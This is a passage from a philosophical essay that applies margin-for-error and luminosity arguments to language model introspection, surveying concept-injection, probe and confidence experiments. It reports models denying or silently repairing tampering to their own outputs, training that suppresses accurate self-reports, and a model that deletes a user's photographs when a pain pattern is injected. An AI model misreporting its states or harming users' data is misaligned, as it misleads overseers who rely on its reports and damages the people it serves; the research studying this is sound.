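The program's case is weaker still because the definition of luminosity covers every subject. If one person can feel cold without being able to know it, then feeling cold isn't luminous, no matter how well some machine might know its own states. Similarly, having a counter above 100 is luminous at most *for* machines of a certain design, because another machine could have such a counter and no program to test it.

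But whether the conditional holds depends on whether the state can change by degrees and how the subject finds out about it, not simply on whether the subject is a person or a machine. A person with good eyesight who sees 101 on a large digital display has no tendency to confuse it with 100. A computer, however, has to measure its processor's temperature with a sensor, and if the true temperature is very slightly above 80°C, the computer may record a temperature below 80°C. The processor's temperature is as much a state of the computer as its counter is.

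### States that no single register stores

Even in a digital machine, many of the states that philosophers care about are unlike the counter. Suppose a forecasting program stores its probability of rain as 0.93 and can read this number exactly. It may still be unclear whether the program is *uncertain* about the rain, because "uncertain" is vague. As Berker notes, Williamson also uses margins for error to explain why nobody can know where the boundary of a vague word lies. If that explanation is right, the program may know everything about its memory and still not know whether 0.93 counts as uncertain.

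The designer could stipulate that the program is "uncertain*" whenever its probabilities for rain and for no rain are both below 0.95. The program could then always tell whether it was uncertain*, just as an observer with accurate instruments can tell whether Puczyłowski's candle is tall*. But it still wouldn't know whether it was uncertain in the ordinary sense. Duncan's subject is in a similar position when she knows that she feels thus but not whether feeling thus is feeling cold.

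A desire may not even be stored as a single number. Imagine a delivery robot whose choices depend on a million stored numbers, all of which change slightly as it learns. Suppose it counts as wanting a full battery if it would choose the charger over another delivery in more than half of the situations it might meet. The robot can read each number exactly, but it can't learn what it wants from any one of them. It could estimate how often it would choose the charger by simulating 1,000 randomly chosen situations. If the true figure is 51%, the estimate will wrongly be half or less about one time in four, and if the true figure is 49%, the estimate will wrongly be more than half about as often.

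The robot therefore needs a margin for error about its own desire, even though it reads its memory without mistakes. With 100,000 simulated situations, the same problem arises at 50.1%. If there were finitely many situations, the robot could check them all, but if it kept learning while it checked, its desire might have changed by the time it finished. The figure of one half was also a stipulation, since the ordinary word "wants" has no exact boundary.

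Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are more like this robot than like the program with the counter. The hardware stores each of their numbers exactly, but whether a model is uncertain or wants something would depend on many of those numbers together. Being digital therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can report such states accurately. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the introspective abilities it observed as "highly limited and context-dependent".

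## Whether language models' self-reports depend on their internal states

Williamson argues that the woman on the cold morning can feel cold without knowing it when she is near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold. At dawn, when she is far from that boundary, she may still know that she feels cold. A language model might not know its own states even in the clearest cases, because what it writes about them might not depend on them. Its statements would then be right only by luck, like the stopped station clock, and there would be no point in asking how large a margin for error they need.

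### How a model produces a report about itself

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and runs them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. The model uses the last layer's activations to calculate a probability for each possible next token. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

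Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, who often describe their own thoughts and feelings. The model can learn to write such descriptions whether or not it has similar states. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini's description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing.

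Comșa and Shanahan think the concept of introspection applies to language models if a model's report accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem fails this test, because Gemini was most likely imitating human writers.

Comșa and Shanahan think that another of Gemini's reports passes. A model's *temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, with a higher temperature making the choice more random. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and judged from this plain sentence that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and judged that its temperature was high. The temperature affected the judgement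 by affecting the sentence.

Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard, which excludes this example. The state must affect the report internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register that it is in the state before saying so. Suppose someone stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. Lindsey would not count the answer "I am thinking about love" as awareness if the model ended with "love" only because that word had become the most probable.

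Accuracy alone is not enough on either definition. A model that calls itself a language model is always right, but it may only be repeating what its developers trained it to say. Its statement could not easily have been false, so it is safe in the philosophers' sense, even if the model made it without any access to its internal states.

### What an outsider could find out

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that Gemini could judge its temperature only in the way that any other reader of the sentence could. They imagine someone who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows that person the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but this isn't introspection. On their definition, an AI system introspects only if it learns about its internal states by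 a process that, though it may be imperfect, is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Song and colleagues tested whether language models can report their own temperature. They asked two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real temperature was, the models nearly always judged it to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. The models then judged one another's sentences. A model's judgements about its own temperature were no better than other models' judgements about it, and no better than chance.

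This undermines Comșa and Shanahan's example, but it is only weak evidence about whether models have access to their activations. The temperature makes a difference only when the program picks a token, after the model has finished calculating, so the activations don't reflect it until then.

Earlier evidence had seemed more favourable. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues further trained (*fine-tuned*) models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan note that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that a model could make these predictions by simulating its answer, without monitoring itself.

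### Injecting a concept

Researchers can change a model's internal state directly, unlike a person's, and then ask the model about it. Lindsey recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models in response to requests such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words, leaving a pattern that roughly represents the concept of bread. *Concept injection* means adding this pattern to a model's activations during a different conversation. Lindsey told the models that he could inject thoughts, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about.

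At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was plainly "no".

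Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied having an injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. In another, it denied having an injected thought, mentioned amphitheaters for no apparent reason, and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters. In that case the model may have learned about its state from its own output, as Gemini did.

Lindsey also inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had intended it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from just before the word, the model accepted it as intended. The conversation was the same both times, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activations, even though the injection made that answer false.

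Someone who read only the conversation could not detect the injection as well as the model does, because the text before the model's answer is the same with and without an injection. But an outsider who could read the activations might detect it with a simple test, such as checking whether the activations were unusually large. Whether the models meet Song and colleagues' standard therefore depends on what the outsider is allowed to look at.

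### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is about

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest downloadable models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither model correctly named the concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Without an injection, Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials and Llama gave none in 50. These samples are small, so a model with a 5% false-alarm rate would still have about a one-in-five chance of producing none in 30 trials.

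Three out of four of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". If the model could detect the injected concept but sometimes misread it, its mistakes should be related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

Their other experiments support this. When they made the injected word appear in the model's previous reply, the model named the concept much more often but detected the injection only slightly more often. When they stopped the injection before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept less. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. The injection may therefore produce many of the correct names by pushing the model towards the word, as in Lindsey's example of "love". So these models can sometimes report that something is unusual, but not that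 they are thinking about a particular concept such as bread.

At one of the better settings, the injections also led Qwen to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported that it had received an injection itself more often than it made either of these claims. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had. At those layers, the injection probably just makes the model more likely to say "yes" to questions of this kind.

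### From the injection to the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how an injection leads to a "yes" in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found that components in the later layers, which they call *gates*, push the model towards "no" by default. An injection sets off many weak signals in earlier layers, and together these suppress the gates.

To test this account, they left the injection in place but reset the gates to their normal values, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection, and the model then claimed to detect an injected thought in up to 25% of those runs. These results are better evidence that the reports depend on internal states than the answers alone are, because they identify some of the internal changes that produce the reports.

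The ability comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. Macar and colleagues also examined OLMo, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. OLMo could distinguish the two kinds of trial only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

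Later training also suppresses correct reports, apparently because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations responsible for refusals, Gemma's detection of weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Another group, whose experiment they cite, raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it lacks information about its internal states.

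Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided yes-or-no questions. Their prompts contained ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to give the right label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not learn anything from its own output. The averages over six ways of labelling were:

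| Model | Correct position after an injection | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Zou and colleagues used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse with others. But a general tendency to say "yes" can't explain how a model finds the right position. The size of the disturbance can't explain it either, because the models did worse than chance when the injected pattern was equally large but random.

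Zou and colleagues traced these answers to two small groups of *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. One group mainly affects whether the model reports a position, and the other which position it reports. They then combined the first group's signals from an injection at one position with the second group's signals from an injection at another. The models reported the position of the second group's injection in 38% to 40% of trials, and that of the first group's in only 3% to 5%.

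### Tampering or just something odd

Singh and colleagues doubt that any of this amounts to introspection in a strong sense. Some of their criticism concerns a different type of experiment, in which researchers label sentences according to the model's own activations and ask the model to predict the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the words did as well as the models or better, so success does not require access to the activations. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that they no longer tracked the sentences' meaning, a model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

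This criticism doesn't apply to concept injection, because the words are the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues accept that these experiments test for access to internal states, but they question what the models detect. In Lindsey's trials, "someone has altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were always true together, so the answers can't show which one a model was responding to.

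Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's results, often classified these trials as injections. When they added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

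These results show that the models can't tell where an unusual state came from, but they may still be able to tell that they are in one. A person with a tune in their head can know it is there without knowing whether they heard it in a shop or it came to them unprompted. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source. Zou and colleagues go further and reject the contrast between introspection and detecting anomalies. They count detecting a change in one's own activations as introspective access, provided the change causes the report internally and the report doesn't simply put the change into words.

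Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its states *as* its own states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It might be very reliable, but it wouldn't represent its own state. We can't tell from behaviour whether a model does more than this, and Singh and colleagues regard Macar and colleagues' work on mechanisms as a first step towards finding out.

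For luminosity, the doubt about representation matters more than the doubt about where a state came from, because luminosity requires knowledge, and knowledge requires belief. A model that reacts reliably to a change in its activations meets one requirement for knowing about the change, but it may have no belief about it.

### Whether there is anyone to introspect

Zakharova raises a more general objection in *Missing the Subject*. She argues that introspection takes time and so needs a subject who persists through it, whereas only the written record connects one step of a conversation with a language model to the next. Introspection also leaves no room for mistakes about whose state it is. Someone who feels hungry may be wrong about whether the feeling is hunger, but they can't sensibly think, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" However, a model that judges its temperature from a sentence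 can sensibly ask whether the sentence is its own. Finally, she argues that the concept of introspection becomes far too broad if it includes any system that monitors and regulates itself.

Luminosity is defined for a subject at a single time, so the lack of a persistent subject is less of a problem here than it may seem. Zakharova herself grants that someone might think a momentary subject could still introspect.

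Her point about mistaken identity is harder to answer. It clearly applies to the temperature example, where the evidence is text that could have come from any source. An injection doesn't change the text before the answer, so a report of one can't rest on textual evidence. But at the layers where Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection, its answers don't seem to be about itself in particular.

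### States that nobody injected

Injection is an artificial disturbance, and a model might detect it without having any access to the states it is normally in. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) gives some reason to think that models don't report even fairly ordinary disturbances. Researchers altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. The probabilities showed that the text after the change was more surprising to all 19 models, yet the models almost never reported tampering. They either lost track of what they were writing or silently repaired the text. When they did mention the oddity, they attributed it to something innocent, such as a typo or a joke. Larger models were not clearly better at reporting the tampering.

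Other work suggests that the components that detect anomalies may also help models report ordinary states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to report certain signals that arise in them without any injection, and these components helped produce the reports. In another experiment that Singh and colleagues discuss, researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions, and the models could then state the weights accurately. However, the models may have stored this information about themselves during training instead of observing their decisions as they made them.

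A model may also be able to report only some of its internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with a human mind, in which most processing is inaccessible. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say the first paper's main finding is that part of the model's activity is reportable and is located in a band of intermediate layers.

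*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that models can have special access to their own states in some tasks under favourable conditions, but not generally or reliably. This seems right. Concept injection experiments show that some models' reports depend on their internal states, because researchers changed only the activations and the answers changed. But the models often report only that something is unusual. For states that arise without injection, most of the evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned to report them. These experiments don't show that an ordinary chatbot's claim to have enjoyed a conversation is any better evidence of enjoyment than Gemini's remark about reading its poem aloud was evidence that it had done so.

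## How precisely language models can report their own states

Some language models can report that their activations are unusual, but these reports could still be very imprecise. Researchers can use concept injection to measure how precise they are, because the strength of an injection varies by degrees, like the feeling of cold in Williamson's anti-luminosity argument, and the experimenter knows exactly how strong each injection is.

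### What a margin for error predicts

Suppose a model works like the noisy switch and reports an injection whenever its internal reading of the change in its activations is above a cut-off. If we measure injection strength in standard deviations of the reading's error, with no injection as strength 0, a cut-off of about 2.33 keeps false alarms to 1%. The model then misses half of the injections at strength 2.33 and detects at least 99% of injections only at strength 4.65 or above.

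Mistakes should therefore be most common near the boundary. If the cut-off for reporting an injection is cautious, most of them should be failures to notice weak injections. A more precise reading of the model's state should narrow this unreliable zone but not remove it.

A model's reports about how reliably it detects injections should be less reliable than its reports of the injections themselves. Suppose we ask the model whether it would detect an injection of this strength at least 99 times out of 100. The correct answer is "yes" from strength 4.65 upwards. If the model's reading is as noisy for this question as for the first, and its cut-off as cautious, it will reliably answer "yes" only from strength 9.3.

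Forcing the model to answer "yes" or "no" should hide the unreliable zone without removing it. At strength 2.33, the model answers "yes" half the time, and each of those answers looks the same as a "yes" at strength 10.

Other failures have nothing to do with a boundary, so a margin for error doesn't predict them. A model can invent details about a state it has correctly detected. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injected pattern for text in capital letters, but it also described the thought as "overly intense", which Lindsey thinks it may have made up. A model can also deny having a clear internal state because its developers trained it to.

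### Running the similar cases

Researchers can restore the same text and activations in a language model, change one thing and run the model again. This is almost exactly how they would test whether the woman's belief is safe, if they could return her to the same moment of the morning with very slightly different sensations.

One way to test a model's report is to draw a new answer from the same probabilities. This shows how easily the model could have missed an injection, but not how easily a correct "yes" could have been false, because the injection is present in every rerun. To test the safety of a "yes", researchers have to change the activations until the reported condition no longer holds, in this case by removing the injection, and count how often the model still says "yes". Claude Opus 4.1 never reported an injection when there was none, so its positive reports seem fairly safe. Most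 of its mistakes are failures to notice an injection.

Resampling can also give the model a graded fact to report. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and let them reason about each dilemma ten times. They averaged the probabilities of each choice, then asked the model to predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose. Across this and three other tasks, models on average judged their own behaviour better than other models did. But ten runs give only a rough target. If each run ends in a definite choice and the true probability of an option is 50%, the share of runs choosing it will be at most 30% or at least 70% about a third of the time.

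Rewording the question can change a model's answer a great deal, even when the injection stays the same. Zou and colleagues asked models which of ten tokens had received an injection, and labeled the tokens with digits, letters or number words, in order or shuffled. Gemma found the right position in 84% of trials with digits in order, but in only 39% with shuffled number words. With no injection, it falsely reported one in none of the trials with letters in order and in half of those with shuffled number words. Llama's rate of false reports ranged from 3% to 87%. A researcher who used only one set of labels could easily have concluded that the reports were safe.

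### How detection changes with strength

Lindsey's results broadly fit the prediction about weak signals. Claude Opus 4.1 typically denied having an injected thought when the injection was weak, and did best at strengths of 2 and 4. At much higher strengths, the concept dominated its answers and the text often became garbled. But the model failed to detect some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others, so strength alone doesn't determine how far a case is from the boundary.

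*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how models' reports change with the strength of a disturbance. The researchers disturbed the activations for one sentence, either by adding random numbers (Gaussian noise) or by setting randomly chosen activations to zero (dropout). Neither disturbance carries a concept that the model could simply output. They asked eight models whether a disturbance had occurred, using 20 versions of the prompt. When there was no disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. As the disturbance grew, the share of "yes" answers from five of the models rose along an S-shaped curve, as the noisy switch predicts. At the highest strengths, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 96% for noise.

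A detection rate that rises with injection strength doesn't by itself show that a model can report its own states. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B seemed to detect injections in its first layer 60% of the time at strength 1 and 97% at strength 5, after correcting for the model's usual preference for "no". But the injections pushed it just as strongly towards "yes" when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two effects had a correlation of 0.999, so the model's answers revealed nothing about the injection.

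Fornasiere and colleagues checked whether the disturbances made the models more likely to say "yes" regardless of the question. They asked, for example, whether an English sentence was in French. The disturbances rarely made the models say "yes" to such questions, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the researchers' curves.

Hahami and colleagues avoided the problem by asking Llama which of two sentences had the stronger injection. For injections at layer 3, it was right 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7, and less often when they were 3 and 5. This fits a margin for error, since close strengths should be harder to tell apart. However, accuracy was only 73% for strengths 2 and 6, which differ by the same amount as 3 and 7. From layer 15 onwards the model did no better than guessing, regardless of how close the two strengths were. Hahami and colleagues suggest that injections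 this late leave too few layers for the model to turn the signal into an answer.

The curves from Fornasiere and colleagues also don't show where the errors come from, because they average over many sentences and prompts. The average would rise smoothly even if the model's answer switched abruptly at a different strength for each sentence. Researchers could test this by taking a single sentence, increasing the strength of one fixed disturbance in very small steps and recording the probability of "yes" at each step. They could then repeat this with slightly different wordings. If the switch is abrupt but its position varies between wordings, the model still needs a margin, because it could easily have switched at a different strength.

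### What training changes

If better readout narrows the unreliable zone, training a model to report injections might do so. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained three Llama models to say which of ten sentences had received an injection. They then tested the models on comparing two injections, which the training had not included. The table gives average accuracy over many layers and strengths for the training method that was best at locating injections:

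| Model | Locating, before | Locating, after | Comparing, before | Comparing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Training made all three models better at locating injections. Another version of the training raised the smallest model's accuracy at comparing the strengths of injections to 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Hahami and colleagues describe this as generalization to a new task, but the model may only have stopped favouring the wrong sentence. At the best layers and strengths, every model reached 100% on both tasks after training. But one injection in those comparisons was always five times as strong as the other, so they don't show how well the models would compare nearly equal strengths.

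Training can also change how willing a model is to say "yes" without changing how well it can tell when "yes" is correct. Fornasiere and colleagues studied Olmo 3.1 32B, which could nearly always say which of two sentences they had disturbed but rarely said "yes" when they showed it a single disturbed sentence. The reluctance came mainly from training on pairs of better and worse answers. In the terms of signal detection theory, this training raised the model's criterion for saying "yes" without lowering its sensitivity. It also made the model say "no" more often to questions it couldn't answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads.

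None of these experiments tests whether training narrows the unreliable zone. Researchers would need to measure detection at many strengths before and after training and compare the two curves at the same false-alarm rate. If detection rose from 10% to 90% over a smaller range of strengths after training, the model's reports would have become more precise. If the curve only moved sideways, training would have changed the model's criterion.

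### Limits of access and limits of reporting

A model may fail to report a state because the information isn't available where it forms its answer, or because the information is available there but doesn't affect the answer. Researchers can tell these cases apart, at least roughly, by comparing the model's report with the output of a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

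Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight downloadable models and asked the models whether anything had changed. He scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen trial with a change gets a higher score than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. In over 11,000 pairs of trials with two of the models, the AUROC was 0.5007. Yet probes detected the change with 96% accuracy in one of these two models and 75% in the other, and made no errors in a small test at later layers.

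The gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's own depends on the model's training and on the layer where researchers inject. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences had received an injection. Early in training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. When they injected at layer 6 instead of the first layer, the probe reached 83% and the model 38%.

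Those early results used an injection four times as large as a typical activation. With an injection only as large as a typical activation, the probe's accuracy at the same stage of training was about 77%. This looks more like a limit of access, since even a probe trained for the task makes more mistakes when the signal is weak. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a better probe might recover more.

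In Ferrara's later experiments, models failed to report changes to their own activations, and weak signals explain little of that failure. For *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara 2026), he added a pattern associated with descriptions of pain to the activations of three models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked what had changed. He tested the two smaller models, and a version of one modified to remove its trained denial of feelings, with three wordings of the question and four strengths of the pattern. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the models never named pain. In the other, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but it also did so in 3 of 120 when it saw only its own altered answers, without the pattern. When he kept the pattern active during the question, at about the strength earlier researchers had used, the models still named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

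Probes could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, so the information was available. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the largest model deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain pattern, but in at most 29% with a sadness pattern. The model's reports barely improved as the pattern grew stronger, though they should have if they had merely needed a wide margin.

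Ferrara could train the two smaller models to name pain correctly on every new task he tried. But the training changed the models, so this doesn't mean the original models were already in a position to know about the state. A model that can't report a strong signal without retraining is like the monitor with no connection to the exact number in a machine's memory. If the condition isn't luminous for such a model, how developers built and trained it explains why, without Williamson's argument.

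### Confidence in a report

Ferrara's earlier experiments also come closest to testing reports about reports. In every trial he could score, one model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, so its answers carried no information. But its confidence ratings were lower when there had been a change, and they distinguished the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. The ratings therefore contained a weak signal that the answers did not show, as the prediction about forced answers suggests.

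The rating was more informative than the answer it rated, but this may not contradict the prediction that reports about reports are less secure, because the rating may just be a finer reading of the same signal. In a better test, researchers would ask a model whether it had received an injection, ask how often it would give the same answer if they repeated the trial, and then run the repetitions to check. If the prediction is right, at some injection strengths the model should reliably report an injection but be unable to say reliably that it would.

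There is more evidence about models' confidence in ordinary answers. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), 33 models answered 1,500 multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. The study scored them by AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. One model scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence was no better than chance. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) also finds that the quality of models' confidence depends on the subject. Training can help, and the models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reached about 0.75.

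*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends using meta-d′, a measure from psychology, instead of AUROC where possible. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* avoids meta-d′ because that measure assumes a choice between two answers, which open-ended questions don't offer.

These scores don't show whether a model's confidence is inaccurate mainly near a boundary. Researchers could test this by asking each question many times and grouping the questions by how often the model gives its most common answer. If a margin for error limits the model's self-knowledge, the model should have most trouble telling whether it favours an answer when its answers are almost evenly split. If it also misjudges this on questions where it nearly always gives the same answer, those mistakes need a different explanation.

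### What counts as similar for a model

Neighbouring cases are similar for the woman on the cold morning because they feel almost the same to her and she is disposed to judge them alike. With a language model, two cases can have similar text but dissimilar activations.

Asking a model about its state can greatly change a probe's measurement of that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for states such as happiness and interest in eight models, and asked the models to rate these states from 0 to 9 during conversations. Asking for a rating typically moved the probe's score by 3.1 standard deviations compared with continuing the conversation, and asking about the length of the last answer moved it just as much. Where ratings and probe scores were clearly related, the score after the question accounted for about 14% of the variation in the ratings, and the score before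 it for about 2%.

It is therefore unclear whether such a rating should match the model's state before the question or after it. Asking the question replaces the earlier state with a rather different one. The ratings are imprecise even for the later state. On a simple linear calculation, a rating that shares 14% of its variation with a state narrows the likely range of that state by only about 7%.

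If every wording that leads to a mistake counts as dissimilar, no report could fail the test. This is the circularity that Cohen complained about, and it could affect a defense of Gemma's reports that uses Srinivasan's link between similarity and shared dispositions to argue that a prompt with shuffled number words isn't similar to one with digits in order. Researchers can avoid some of the circularity by choosing the wordings before they see the answers.

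Researchers can also look at how the model produces its answers. Zou and colleagues identified the attention heads behind the reports using only labels that were digits in order, but changing those heads affected the reports on average across all six ways of labelling. This suggests that the model relies on much the same mechanism whichever labels it sees. If so, its mistakes with shuffled labels have a similar basis to its correct answers with ordered ones, so the mistakes count against the safety of the correct answers.
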